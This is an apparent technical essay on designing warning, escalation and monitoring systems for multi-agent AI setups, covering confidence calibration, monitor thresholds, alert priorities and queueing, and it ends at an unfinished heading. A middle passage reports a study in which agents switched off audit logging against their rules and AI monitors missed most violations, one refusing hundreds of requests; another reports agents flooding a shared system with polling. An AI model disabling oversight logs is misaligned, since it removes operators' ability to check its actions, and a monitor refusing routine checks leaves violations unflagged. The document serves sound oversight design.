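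Estimates made during the work were not much better. Confidence dropped as the work went on in 97% of the Claude runs and 71% of the GPT runs, but by similar amounts whether the run succeeded or failed. An orchestrator that treated growing doubt as a warning would have stopped successful runs as well as failing ones.

Developers can correct overconfidence by comparing past estimates with results. For GPT-5.2 Codex, a statistical correction cut the average gap between confidence and success from 42 percentage points to 1. But this kind of correction doesn't change how tasks are ranked. A successful task had only a 58% chance of getting a higher estimate than a failed one, compared with 50% for random guessing.

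Some newer models do better. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol reported about 98% confidence in its answers and was right about 82% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated, though mildly overconfident when the evidence it needed was buried. Results also depend on the task. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found agents' confidence too high but still useful for ranking. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models on guessing a writer's age. For five of them, confidence was either unrelated to accuracy or tended to be higher when they were wrong. A developer therefore needs confidence and accuracy figures for the particular model and kind of task.

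Training can also make an agent's confidence estimates more accurate. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) had a small model state its confidence at every step of simulated household tasks and rewarded it for estimates close to the eventual outcome. The average calibration gap fell from 42 points to under 12, and the model completed as many tasks as before. It learned to recognize from the first step which tasks it would fail, but it was much less able to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. An orchestrator could use such estimates to decide which assignments need extra checking, but they would be less useful for noticing that a task has started to go wrong.

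Zhang and colleagues argue that an outside auditor is better than asking an agent to check itself, because the agent will repeat the reasoning behind its mistake. This is plausible, but their experiment doesn't test it. Their self-reflection method scored far below AgentForesight, but it used a different model from the one that produced the runs, so no agent was reviewing its own work. AgentForesight also had special training that the self-reflection method lacked.

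### Agents apply thresholds of their own

An agent whose confidence is accurate may still escalate too often or too rarely. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) asked eight models to predict outcomes such as whether a hotel guest would cancel, and either act on the prediction or pass the case to a person. They first told each model how accurate a simple prediction rule was for that kind of case. They then estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time.

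If the person it escalates to always decides correctly, an agent should escalate when its chance of being right is below 1 − *c*/*L*, where *c* is the penalty for escalating and *L* is the penalty for an error. The models weren't told either penalty. Their estimated thresholds ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini to over 100% for two models, which tended to escalate even when a prediction was almost certain to be right. GPT-5-mini behaved as if an error were about twice as bad as an escalation, and the smaller GPT-5-nano, with a threshold of 91%, behaved as if it were 11 times as bad.

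Miscalibration shifts these thresholds further. If an error is four times as bad as an escalation, an agent should act on its own only when its accuracy is above 75%. An agent that overestimates its accuracy by 15 percentage points will act on its own whenever its true accuracy is above 60%. At 60% accuracy, acting is on average 1.6 times as bad as escalating.

Stating the costs in the prompt helped mainly when the model could also reason at length. At a cost ratio of four to one, Qwen3.5-9B made the right choice 62% of the time with neither change, 64% with only the costs stated, 62% with only more reasoning, and 79% with both. For GPT-5-mini, both changes together raised the figure from 65% to 87%.

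DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also trained Qwen3.5-9B to work out the expected cost step by step. After training, it chose correctly almost every time, even on a kind of decision it had not trained on. When it had to guess the accuracy figure, it chose correctly only about 84% of the time. Ordinary code can do the same arithmetic without training. Developers could have subagents report their findings, then use software to estimate the probability from past cases and apply the threshold.

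### Thresholds that fail in a new setting

A threshold that works in testing may fail when conditions change. Chidichimo (2026), in *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems*, tested this with groups of agents that all ran on the same Llama model. In one task, the agents configured software and had to keep audit logging on. In another, they approved requests and had to check identities first. Each task had 100 neutral episodes, 100 in which the agents had an incentive to break the rule, and 100 in which they were under pressure.

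The agents made 4,200 decisions and broke a rule in 503 of them, every time by switching off logging. They did so in 13% of the neutral logging decisions, 40% of those with an incentive and 10% of those under pressure.

Before each decision, monitors read the rule and everything the deciding agent could see, then estimated the probability that it would break the rule. Chidichimo set each monitor's threshold using only the neutral episodes, at the lowest score that gave 95% precision. If no score did, the monitor raised as many warnings as there were violations. The thresholds then stayed fixed for the 2,800 decisions made with an incentive or under pressure:

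| Monitor | Precision | Recall | 95% interval for recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 1% | 1% to 72% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 81% | 66% | 11% to 76% |

Astra's few warnings were all correct, so it had perfect precision, but it missed nearly all of the roughly 400 violations. A developer who looked only at precision would not have noticed the misses.

Both monitors' estimates were good, but Astra's threshold was far too high. If each monitor had flagged its 503 highest-scoring decisions out of the full 4,200, precision and recall would both have been 72% for Astra and 74% for Gemini. The wide intervals, which come from repeating the procedure on resampled episodes, show that a slightly different set of neutral episodes could have produced a very different threshold. The demand for 95% precision may have contributed to this sensitivity, since it can make the threshold depend on a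 few of the highest scores. The sensitivity may have contributed as much to the failure as the change of setting did.

A third monitor, Claude Fable 5.1, refused to answer 649 of the 4,200 requests, including 151 that preceded violations. Counting refusals as warnings gave the monitor 28% precision and 27% recall at the transferred threshold. Excluding the refused requests gave it 78% precision and 75% recall. Software that treated a refusal as permission to continue would have let those 151 violations through.

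Monitors did much better when they could see the command the agent had chosen. With that information, Astra and Gemini both reached 98% precision and recall when they flagged as many decisions as there were violations. If software can hold a command until a monitor has read it, nobody needs to predict what the agent will do. In this case, a fixed rule blocking any command to switch off logging would have been enough.

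### Setting, recording and revising a threshold

The following procedure works for a monitor's score, an agent's stated confidence or any other signal that a developer can compare with past results.

1. Write down the problem, the response and the two costs. Estimate the loss from a plausible case, counting only what the response would prevent. Express the handling cost in the same unit, and estimate it for a busy receiver as well as an idle one.

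2. Collect past cases with known outcomes from every setting in which the system will run. Keep the harmless ones, since the false-alarm rate depends on them. If the collection contains an unusually large share of failures, recalculate precision for the share expected in use.

3. Compare several thresholds. For each, multiply the expected number of missed problems by the loss and the expected number of warnings by the handling cost, then add the two. Choose the threshold with the lowest total that the receiver can keep up with in its busiest minutes.

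4. Check that the threshold is stable. Set it again on random subsets of the cases, and then with one whole setting left out. If recall swings as widely as Astra's did, collect more real problems or choose a less extreme threshold.

5. Decide what happens when the monitor refuses, times out or returns something unreadable. For an action that nobody can undo, the safer default is to hold it and send a warning.

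6. Record the threshold together with the monitor's model version and instructions, the cases used to set it, and the expected precision, recall and number of warnings per day. Name the person who can change it. How urgent each warning should be, and how early it has to arrive, are separate decisions.

7. Revise the threshold when the model, the instructions, the tasks or the receiver's workload changes, and investigate if the number of warnings moves far from the forecast. A monitor that normally sends 105 a day and suddenly sends 5 may have stopped detecting problems. Spot checks of unflagged actions are unlikely to reveal this quickly when problems are rare. In the example with 10,000 actions a day, a person who reviewed 200 unflagged actions daily would find a missed critical one about every 200 days while the monitor was working normally. Even if it stopped catching anything, the reviewer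 would typically need about ten days to find the first one. Planting known problems gives an answer much sooner.

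## Setting the urgency of a warning

The expected-cost rule determines whether a warning is worth sending. When several warnings arrive together, the system also has to decide how soon each needs a response.

### Severity and time left

As with plant alarms, urgency depends on how bad the consequence would be and how much time is left to prevent it. IEC 60601-1-8, the international standard for alarms on medical equipment, takes the same approach. According to Har-El's *Subclause 6.1.2*, which explains the relevant clause, manufacturers should mainly consider how severe the harm would be and how soon it would begin. A stopped heart is an "immediate" problem because it can injure or kill within seconds to several minutes. High blood pressure is "prompt" because the harm takes at least several minutes to develop, and a failed feeding pump is "delayed" because the harm takes many minutes or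 hours.

The hospital software in *Design of a novel multifunction decision support/alerting system for in-patient acute care* defines the same terms by whether people have enough time to correct the problem by hand. They usually don't if the warning is "immediate", and usually do if it is "prompt". This definition suits AI agents better than a fixed number of minutes. Four minutes is plenty for an orchestrator that responds in ten seconds, but too short for one that must wait for a five-minute command to finish.

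For an orchestrator that checks its messages every five minutes, a decision table might look like this:

| Consequence | Too soon to wait for the next check | Later, but before the job ends | After the job, or no deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious and permanent | High | Medium | Medium |
| Expensive but repairable | High | Medium | Low |
| Minor | Low | Low | Record only |

A high-priority warning makes the orchestrator stop its current work. The orchestrator handles a medium-priority warning at its next check, before it assigns anything new, and a low-priority warning before it declares the job finished. A warning marked "record only" requires no response.

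A warning about a minor loss is low priority even when the loss is imminent, because the interruption would probably do more harm than the loss. If a loss would be permanent but has no deadline, the warning is still medium priority, because the orchestrator could create a deadline at any time by scheduling a deletion.

Software should recalculate a warning's priority as time passes and plans change. Suppose subagent 2 is going to delete the old database at 18:00, and stopping it takes one minute. The response must start by 17:59, so the backup warning would begin at medium priority and become high at 17:54.

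If responding to a warning takes longer than the time left, even the highest priority is not enough, and the system needs automatic protection, as Har-El notes for medical equipment. In the earlier timeline, the orchestrator would have decided ten seconds too late if the deletion had been due at 14:03.

### Keeping the evidence in its own field

Some systems factor the strength of the evidence into the priority. A 60% chance of losing customer records and a certain but modest loss might then both be rated "medium". The orchestrator couldn't tell them apart, even though the first needs an immediate check and the second can wait.

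When a warning has separate fields for priority and evidence, the orchestrator can use the priority to decide when to respond and the evidence to help choose the response. Pausing the deletion has almost no downside, so it makes sense even at 60%. Rebuilding the new server from a fresh backup takes a lot of work and should wait for a recount.

Har-El partly disagrees, advising manufacturers to consider an alarm's accuracy as well when they set its priority. That is reasonable for a monitor that conveys urgency through a single sound, but a message between agents can include both urgency and accuracy. Evidence can still break a tie between two warnings of equal priority.

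A wrong confidence figure can also do harm. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) simulated the sorting of computer security alerts and found that misleading confidence signals led to worse decisions than the baseline display. An orchestrator can check a record count for itself, but not a bare "90% confident".

### What existing scales require of the receiver

Aviation, medicine and software all have priority scales. FAA (2022) gives the US aviation regulator's rule on cockpit alerts, and IEC (2020) amended the medical standard's definitions. The Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting AI applications to outside tools, lists eight levels in *Logging*. It takes them from syslog, an older standard for computer log messages.

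| Scale | Level | What the receiver must do |
|---|---|---|
| Flight deck (FAA) | Warning | Notice at once and respond at once |
| | Caution | Notice at once and respond afterward |
| | Advisory | Notice, and perhaps respond later |
| Medical equipment (IEC) | High | Interrupt current work |
| | Medium | Re-plan current work |
| | Low | Plan future work |
| Agent tools (Model Context Protocol) | Emergency, alert, critical, error, warning, notice, info, debug | Nothing |

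The same word can indicate different levels of urgency in different systems. On a flight deck, "warning" is the highest level. In the protocol, it is the fifth highest of eight, and its example is the use of an outdated feature, which resembles subagent 3's report about the software library. A developer who combines messages from several systems should match their levels by the response each requires rather than by name.

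In the Model Context Protocol, the "alert" level means that somebody must act immediately, for example because data has been corrupted. But the protocol doesn't require the receiving application to act on the message or even display it. In the version of July 28, 2026, a tool may send log messages only if the application asked for them in that request. That version also deprecated the logging feature, and according to the protocol's guide for Python programmers, nothing in the protocol replaces it. Developers therefore need to build their own channel for warnings.

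Aircraft designers sometimes hold alerts back. The FAA's *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010), which explains how to comply with the rule, recommends this when an alert could cause a hazard by distracting the crew or prompting a response, for example during takeoff or landing. A pilot who abandons a takeoff at high speed over a trivial fault may run off the end of the runway. Designers have to show that the delay doesn't make the flight less safe, and if the crew held the alert back manually, a clear indication that they did so must stay visible.

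In the migration, software could hold back low-priority warnings during the few minutes when subagent 3 switches the applications over. High-priority warnings would still reach the orchestrator, which would also see how many others were waiting.

The FAA's guidance also allows an alert to move up a level in certain phases of flight. Similarly, the backup warning matters far more just before a deletion.

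### Likelihood alarms

A likelihood alarm has several levels that show how probable the problem is, such as yellow for "possible" and red for "almost certain". Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested such alarms in 1988 on people who did a tracking task while watching a numerical display. They found that the alarms could help people divide their attention between tasks without necessarily adding to their load.

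*Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, 2014) compared three alarm systems in a simulated chemical plant. 44 students placed orders that required mental arithmetic while an automatic system checked 100 containers, 30 of them faulty. Each system raised 68 alerts, 43% of them real. The students had five seconds to decide whether to repair each container and had no other information about it.

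With only red alerts, students answered 38 of the 68. When the system had two colors, they answered all 16 red alerts, which were 88% reliable, but only 12 of the 52 yellow ones, which were 29% reliable. With three colors, they answered all 16 red alerts, 12 of 18 amber ones (50% reliable) and 1 of 34 yellow ones (18% reliable). Multiplying these responses by the reliability of each color gives a rough picture of the results:

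| Alert colors | Faulty containers repaired | Sound containers repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 16 | 22 |
| Red and yellow | 18 | 10 |
| Red, amber and yellow | 20 | 9 |

Students made fewer wrong decisions with either likelihood system, because they made fewer unnecessary repairs. The number of faults they missed did not differ significantly, but with about 15 students per group, a moderate difference could have gone undetected.

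Students lost as many points for an unnecessary repair as for a missed fault, so ignoring a yellow alert was the right choice. But an orchestrator that ignored a 29% chance of losing 40,000 customer records would be making a serious mistake.

Wiczorek and colleagues also suspected that students had treated yellow like green, which would turn the three colors into an ordinary alarm with a stricter threshold. Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2019), in *Do we really need more stages?*, tested this by adding such an alarm to the comparison. People who used it missed the fewest problems, even though the alarm itself missed more than the others did, probably because they answered more of its alerts.

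A "possible" warning may therefore help a person little more than no warning at all. Software can make better use of that level if the developer requires a specific response to it, such as an automatic recount. None of these experiments shows whether a language model would ignore yellow warnings as the students did.

### Who should set the priority

Subagent 5 has its own count but no information about the deletion. The orchestrator has the schedule, but it must read a warning before ranking it, which uses the attention that ranking was meant to save. Its ranking may also depend on how forcefully the sender words the warning. A fixed rule is unaffected by wording, but it covers only the situations its designers foresaw.

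In *Dynamic Attentional Context Scoping* (Patel, 2026), each agent marks its own request for help as low, medium or high priority. A high-priority request can interrupt the orchestrator while it is helping another agent. In tests with scripted agents, Patel's orchestrator gave the right guidance 90% to 98% of the time, compared with 21% to 60% for one that saw every agent's full context at once. That comparison tests the effect of keeping the agents' contexts separate. Patel didn't test the interrupt rule on its own, so the result doesn't show that agents choose sensible priorities.

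In aircraft and medical equipment, designers usually set the priority of each type of alert in advance. An agent system can combine these preset priorities with information from the agents. The subagent reports the facts, and software looks up the deadline and applies the decision table. The orchestrator can then raise the priority, or lower it if it records a reason. In the migration, the software would find the deletion at 14:04 and mark the backup warning high, even if subagent 5 had suggested medium.

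This requires a schedule of irreversible actions and a record of which resources hold the same data. Without that record, the software wouldn't connect a fault in the backup with the deletion of the old database. A warning of permanent loss is medium priority only if the schedule is complete and shows no deadline. If the software can't determine whether there is a deadline, for example because part of the schedule is missing, it should treat the warning as high priority until the orchestrator finds out. This rule will cause some unnecessary interruptions, so it shouldn't apply to smaller losses.

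Urgency stated in untrusted text, such as a web page or email that a subagent has read, must not set a warning's priority.

### Priority inflation

Marking a warning "high" gets a faster response and has no drawback for the sender. In Patel's system, it also helps protect the sender's status summary, because the software shortens the summaries of less urgent agents first when the context window runs short of space. Agents can overstate urgency without meaning to, since a subagent that sees only its own part of the job can't compare its problem with anyone else's. As more warnings are marked high, real emergencies have to wait behind less urgent ones.

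Aviation and medicine both try to use their highest warning levels sparingly. The FAA limits the use of red and amber for anything other than alerts, so that crews don't become desensitized to them. Har-El recommends giving each alarm the lowest priority that the risk analysis allows, and notes that many kinds of medical equipment need no high-priority alarms.

IEC classes an alarm as non-actionable if it is marked high but could wait as long as a low-priority one, even if the alarm is accurate. A reviewer can use this definition to audit an agent system by sampling past high-priority warnings and checking how many needed action within the time that "high" implies. If only 10 of 40 did, three-quarters were ranked too high. The reviewer should also sample low-priority warnings, since checking only for exaggerated urgency would push every label down.

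A quota limits the share of warnings that can be labeled high priority. Industrial plants aim for about 5%, but a strict limit would be dangerous in an agent system because a real emergency might come after the quota had run out. It is safer to let every warning through and use the quota to trigger a review of the sender's labels. The percentage should also be measured over many jobs, since a single emergency among six warnings already exceeds 5%.

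No component should be able to downgrade a warning in certain categories, such as permanent data loss, exposed passwords or a monitor that has stopped working. The orchestrator could still close such a warning after checking the facts. The list of categories should be short, and software should assign warnings to them based on facts such as the command and the affected resource. If senders chose the category, they would exaggerate that instead of the priority level, and report minor faults as data loss.

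### What a warning should contain

IEC's amendment requires every device that announces an alarm to identify its source. It also recommends including the urgency, the type of cause, and the patient or equipment concerned. For an agent system, the backup warning might look like this:

| Field | Content | Who fills it in |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The backup is missing 40,000 customer records | Subagent 5 |
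| Evidence | One count at 13:59 found 1,240,000 records in the old database and 1,200,000 in the backup; some may be duplicates | Subagent 5 |
| Affected resource | Customer records | Subagent 5, from a fixed list |
| Deadline | 14:04, when subagent 2 deletes the old database | Software, from the schedule |
| Reversibility | Permanent after the deletion | Software, from a fixed rule |
| Action already taken | None; the deletion is still scheduled | Subagent 5 and software |
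| Must acknowledge | Orchestrator, by 14:02 | Software |

The evidence field should describe how the sender got its result, so that the orchestrator can repeat the check. The field for action already taken prevents two agents from making the same repair and reveals any well-meant step that made things worse.

Patel's request format is simpler. It contains the agent's name, some context, a question, the urgency, and whether the agent has stopped work to wait for an answer. The question is useful because it specifies what the orchestrator must decide. However, the format has no separate fields for a deadline or an affected resource, so software would have to extract them from the text before applying the decision table.

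A warning system should distinguish acknowledging a warning from accepting responsibility for it. In the medical standard, acknowledging an alarm only silences it. A person separately accepts or rejects responsibility for the problem, and if no answer arrives within a set time, the system records that nobody is responding. Agent software could use the same three outcomes and try another receiver after a rejection or a timeout. A message that the orchestrator has only read would still count as unanswered.

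### Merging duplicates without losing confirmation

One fault can produce many messages. Subagent 5 may repeat its warning every 30 seconds, and other agents may report the fault's consequences. The FAA recommends combining alerts that follow from one fault into a single higher-level alert. The IEC classifies an alarm as non-actionable if the operator already knows about the condition.

But a second report can also be independent confirmation, and a system that discards it loses evidence. Suppose the backup warning has a 60% chance of being right, or odds of 3 to 2. Subagent 7 then compares the customer totals by a different method and also finds a gap. If that method is nine times as likely to show a gap when records are missing as when they aren't, the odds rise to 27 to 2, or 93%.

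If subagent 7 had only repeated what subagent 5 told it, the chance would still be 60%. An orchestrator that mistook three such copies for independent checks would calculate a chance of over 99.9%. A merged warning should therefore list each report with its sender, time and method, and state the number of independent checks rather than the number of messages.

Software can match reports by their affected resource, which would link "backup incomplete" to "customer totals don't match". It should merge them only if the same response would deal with both. The merged warning should take the earliest deadline and the highest priority from the reports it combines, and the software should notify the orchestrator again if a new report changes either one.

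Merging too many warnings can hide a separate problem. *Role of Large Clinical Datasets From Physiologic Monitors* describes patient monitors that sort alarms into three groups and announce only the most serious in each. While an alarm for paired extra heartbeats is active, the monitor doesn't announce a detected pause in the heartbeat, because the pause has a lower priority. The other alarms appear in a drop-down list, but a nurse has to know to look there. An agent system could hide a problem in the same way if it merged the backup warning with the password warning because both concerned the old database. Stopping the deletion would save the records without addressing the stolen passwords.

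### Ranking the six warnings

At 14:00 the orchestrator in the database migration should handle its warnings in this order:

1. Missing customer records (high). The loss would be permanent and is four minutes away. The orchestrator should pause the deletion first and then have the records recounted.

2. Unauthorized password access (high). If the warning is right, somebody may be copying passwords now, and nobody can take them back. It ranks below the missing records only because the evidence is so weak, since moving passwords is subagent 4's job. Software can check where the passwords are going while the orchestrator deals with the deletion.

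3. 80% of the budget used (low). Little money is at stake, but suppose the budget will run out at 14:30, before the job ends. The orchestrator has to adjust its plans before then.

4. Postal codes in the wrong format (low). This loss is slightly larger than the one from the budget, but subagent 6 can correct twelve codes at any time before the job ends, so waiting costs nothing.

5. Slower search (record only). The two-second delay is a nuisance with no deadline, and engineers can deal with it after the migration.

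6. Outdated library (record only). Nobody can act on it during the migration, so it belongs in the final summary.

If the deletion were due at 18:00, the warning about missing records would drop to medium and the password warning would come first. The orchestrator would have almost four hours to recount the records, while any theft of passwords would already be under way.

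## Interrupting, queueing or batching: how a warning reaches the orchestrator

A priority level determines how soon a warning needs a response, but not whose work should stop for it. Holding up subagent 2 for ten minutes costs almost nothing, whereas holding up the orchestrator can delay all eight subagents. Designers can choose from five methods:

| Method | What happens | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
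| Halt before the action | Software holds a risky command until the orchestrator or an automatic check clears it | Nobody could undo the action, and software can recognize it in advance |
| Interrupt at once | The orchestrator abandons its current step | The harm would come before the step ends |
| Interrupt at the next safe point | The orchestrator finishes its current step and then reads the warning | The harm is at least a few steps away |
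| Queue | The orchestrator reads the warning after those ahead of it | The warning needs its own decision, but not soon |
| Batch | Software collects warnings and delivers them together | The warnings are minor or have a common cause |

A safe point is a moment when an agent can stop without leaving something half done. If a warning stops subagent 3 after it has switched seven of the company's twelve applications to the new server, those seven will write to the new database while the other five still write to the old one, and somebody will have to merge the records later. Stopping a language model mid-step also wastes the step, because software has to cut off the text the model is writing or the command it is waiting for.

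Halting stops the agent that is about to do harm without interrupting the orchestrator. If software holds the deletion until the backup check has passed, the 14:04 deadline no longer applies, and subagent 5's warning can wait for a safe point.

*Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People* (McFarlane, 2002) offers another way to divide up the choices. McFarlane points out that interruptions cause mistakes but are unavoidable in some work, including the supervision of automated services. An immediate interruption reaches the person at once. In a negotiated one, the person learns that a message is waiting and chooses when to take it. In a mediated one, another component picks the moment. Scheduled interruptions come at set times. In the 1,000-agent run Martin describes, for example, the lead agent received 19 automatic reminders of the time remaining, about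 one every 90 minutes.

McFarlane (1998), in *Interruption of People in Human-Computer Interaction*, tested ways of coordinating interruptions on 36 people, and the results pointed to tradeoffs among them. Negotiation has a weakness when used for warnings, because the orchestrator has to judge from a short notice whether the full message can wait. Mediation suits the database migration better because software can check both the deletion schedule and what the orchestrator is doing.

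### When an interruption is worth its cost

Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel (2013), in *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*, worked out how a mediator could choose the moment. They designed their method for email alerts, and it compares the cost of interrupting a person now with the cost of waiting until that person would have checked for messages anyway. In its simplest form, an interruption is worthwhile when

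*r* × *d* > *c*

where *r* is the loss per minute of delay, *d* is the number of minutes until the next check, and *c* is the cost of breaking into the current work. The cost of handling the message itself drops out, because the receiver will have to handle it sooner or later.

The software may not know what the receiver is doing, so Horvitz and colleagues average *c* over the possibilities. If the orchestrator has a 25% chance of being in the middle of a plan that would cost $6 to redo, and is otherwise idle, the expected cost of an interruption is $1.50. They inferred office workers' activity from calendars, room noise and keyboard use. Agent software can usually check whether the model is running.

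Suppose subagent 6 is waiting for an answer, and the delay costs $0.40 a minute. If the orchestrator will check its messages in three minutes, waiting costs $1.20, which is less than the cost of interrupting, so the question should wait. If the next check is ten minutes away, waiting costs $4, and interrupting is cheaper.

Grouping messages can justify an interruption that no single message would justify alone. For example, if three subagents are each losing $0.40 a minute, a three-minute delay costs $3.60 in total. One combined interruption might cost $2 because the message is longer, but that is still less than the cost of the delay. Horvitz and colleagues caution that adding up the value of separate messages can overstate the benefit when the messages concern the same thing, as duplicate warnings do.

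A constant loss per minute describes a deadline poorly. Delaying the backup warning costs nothing until it is too late for the orchestrator to stop the deletion, and then it costs an expected $120,000. The method of Horvitz and colleagues allows losses that change over time, but when the deadline is known, software only needs to compare the time of the next check with the latest time the response can start.

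### How long warnings wait in a queue

Suppose an orchestrator receives an average of 20 warnings an hour, at random times. Each takes an average of two minutes to handle, with many taking less and a few taking much longer (an exponential distribution). Warnings therefore take up 40 minutes of every hour on average, leaving the orchestrator 20 minutes free.

Even so, the average warning waits four minutes, because warnings sometimes arrive close together and one that takes a long time to handle delays everything behind it. If λ warnings arrive per hour and the orchestrator can handle μ per hour, the average wait in hours is λ / (μ × (μ − λ)). Here that is 20 / (30 × 10), or one-fifteenth of an hour.

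Critical warnings can go to the front of the queue, where they either wait for the orchestrator to finish handling the current warning or preempt it. The table assumes that the orchestrator later resumes a preempted warning where it stopped, and that switching takes no time.

| Rule | Average wait, critical | Average wait, others | Critical warnings not finished within four minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
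| First come, first served | 4 minutes | 4 minutes | 51% |
| One an hour critical, priority only | 1.4 minutes | 4.1 minutes | 32% |
| One an hour critical, with preemption | 4 seconds | 4.2 minutes | 14% |
| 15 an hour critical, priority only | 2.7 minutes | 8 minutes | 45% |
| 15 an hour critical, with preemption | 2 minutes | 10 minutes | 37% |

Priority alone leaves a wait of 1.4 minutes because two-thirds of critical warnings arrive while the orchestrator is busy, and the warning in progress then takes another two minutes on average. Preemption removes nearly all of that wait as long as critical warnings are rare. If priority inflation raises the number of critical warnings to 15 an hour, they mostly wait for each other. The average wait across all 20 warnings is four minutes in every row because ranking only shifts delay between warnings.

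In the migration, the orchestrator has four minutes to stop the deletion. If it handles warnings in order of arrival, it will finish about half of them too late. Even with preemption and one critical warning an hour, it will finish 14% of them too late, nearly always because the handling itself takes more than four minutes.

A shorter first response can fix that, though a faster queue can't. The orchestrator can take ten seconds to pause the deletion as soon as it reaches the backup warning, then investigate for as long as it needs. The chance of being too late is then 35% with first come, first served, 10% with priority and 0.5% with preemption.

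Without priorities, the average wait rises from 10 minutes at 25 warnings an hour to 28 minutes at 28 an hour. At 30 an hour, the queue grows without limit. More even handling times also shorten the wait. If every warning took exactly two minutes, the average wait at 20 an hour would be two minutes instead of four. A developer could therefore have the orchestrator hand any investigation that runs past three minutes to a subagent.

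These figures are probably optimistic. They leave out the orchestrator's other work, and a single fault often causes several warnings at once, so real warnings cluster more than randomly timed ones would.

### Starvation, priority inversion and livelock

Computer engineers have found several ways that priorities and interrupts can go wrong. One is starvation, where urgent work keeps arriving and less urgent work never gets its turn. If 20 high-priority and 15 low-priority warnings arrive each hour, and each takes two minutes to handle, the high-priority ones take 40 minutes. The remaining 20 minutes are enough for only 10 low-priority warnings, so the backlog grows by five an hour.

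A common way to keep low-priority items from waiting indefinitely is aging, which raises an item's priority the longer it waits. In an agent system, aging should stop at medium priority, or an old warning about postal codes could eventually interrupt the orchestrator while it handles an emergency. Developers could also have the orchestrator take one low-priority warning after every five others.

Priority inversion makes urgent work wait for less urgent work. It caused repeated computer resets on NASA's Mars Pathfinder lander in 1997. A low-priority weather task had locked a resource that a high-priority task needed. Medium-priority tasks then kept the weather task from running, so it couldn't release the lock. Because the high-priority task had not finished, a safety timer reset the computer. Engineers fixed the problem from Earth by turning on priority inheritance, which temporarily raises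 a task holding a lock to the priority of the most urgent task waiting for that lock.

The same thing could happen in the migration. Suppose the orchestrator must edit the job schedule to cancel the deletion, but subagent 8 has locked the schedule while it copies the details into the documentation. If the system has limited computing capacity and gives it to subagents 6 and 7 first, subagent 8 can't finish, and the deletion stays on the schedule. Priority inheritance would let subagent 8 run at once. A way to stop subagent 2 without needing a lock would be safer still.

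In the 1990s, Jeffrey Mogul and K. K. Ramakrishnan developed a well-known remedy for livelock, in which a machine spends all its time on interrupts and gets no work done. In their design, the first network packet to arrive raises an interrupt. The computer then turns off further network interrupts and polls for packets, up to a fixed quota at a time, until it has caught up. If it is overloaded, it discards packets before spending much time on them.

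An orchestrator could work similarly. One warning would interrupt it, and it would then read any others from a list before accepting further interruptions of the same or lower priority. But it shouldn't discard warnings the way a network discards packets, because network programs commonly resend lost packets, whereas a subagent may send a warning once and finish. Instead, software can merge repeated warnings and store the rest.

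Agents that do resend can themselves cause an overload. Anthropic asked agents to manage job queues for a system with limited capacity. When the agents had no other way to coordinate, they set up background programs that polled the system 30 times a second to get their jobs through. In one run, the system received 2.4 million job requests and accepted 117.

Each agent may have been acting sensibly, since more requests meant more chances. Anthropic presents the result as a failure of conformity, in which similar agents all make the same choice, and suggests a central forum where they could agree on rules. The experiment involved job requests, not warnings, but a subagent that gets no reply to an urgent warning might well start repeating it. A receipt would remove one reason to repeat the warning, and a limit per sender would contain the damage if the subagent repeated it anyway. The limit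 should apply only to copies of the same warning, so that it can't block the subagent's warning about a new problem.

### An orchestrator that focuses on one agent

Patel's system, Dynamic Attentional Context Scoping (DACS), combines queueing, batching and preemption. The orchestrator normally holds a registry with an entry for each agent, covering its task, its status, its latest output and the urgency of any request. Each entry can use up to 200 tokens, so ten agents need at most 2,000.

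When an agent asks for help, the orchestrator enters focus mode. Software builds a new context with that agent's task, its earlier exchanges with the orchestrator and its current output, plus the short entries for the other agents. The orchestrator answers the question and returns to the registry.

When a high-urgency request interrupts a focus session, the software saves the unfinished session, builds a context for the new agent, and later resumes the old session if the question is still open. Medium-urgency requests wait in a queue while the agent continues on a default path, and low-urgency requests go into a batch.

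Falling back on a default action when the orchestrator is busy is risky for warnings. If subagent 2 asked whether to go ahead and marked the question "medium", the default might be to delete the database before the orchestrator answered. For an irreversible action, the default should be to wait.

In Patel's tests with scripted agents, DACS's lead over an orchestrator that saw every agent's full context at once grew with the size of the team:

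| Agents | DACS, correct guidance | One shared context |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 97% | 60% |
| 5 | 97% | 39% |
| 10 | 90% | 21% |

An answer counted as correct if it contained at least one expected keyword, which is a crude measure. Some answers in the shared-context condition counted as correct even though they addressed another agent's problem, because they happened to contain the right word. A language model that judged samples of the answers agreed with the keyword scores 95% to 98% of the time, but it was the same model that had served as the orchestrator.

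The shared-context baseline was also rather easy to beat. With three agents, the shared context contained only about 1,200 tokens in a window of over 200,000, so lack of space can't explain the poor scores. The orchestrator seems to have mixed up the agents' problems. Clearer labels, or placing the relevant agent's context last, might have fixed part of this, but Patel didn't test any such intermediate design.

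The advantage was smaller with autonomous agents that wrote their own questions. DACS gave correct guidance 80% of the time with three agents and 84% with five, compared with 63% for the shared context either way. A second model used as a judge found similar gains. These results are better evidence than the scripted tests, though they cover only small teams running on one model.

None of these tests isolated the effect of preemption. As described, the rule lets any high-urgency request interrupt any session, even an equally urgent one. If a request with an hour to spare arrived while the orchestrator was dealing with the backup, it would interrupt that work with only four minutes left to fix the problem. A better rule would let a warning interrupt only if it had higher priority, or equal priority and an earlier deadline.

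Focus mode can also hide the connection that makes a warning important. While the orchestrator concentrates on subagent 5, it sees only a short entry for subagent 2, which may not mention the deletion. In one of Patel's scripted scenarios, five agents depended on each other's work, and DACS still scored 94%, against 57% for the shared context. But the designer had prepared answers to each agent's questions in advance, whereas the danger to the customer records arises from the combination of two agents' tasks. If software added the affected resource and the deadline to a warning, the orchestrator would not have to find the connection itself.

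### Subagents that pause, and listeners that cut in too early

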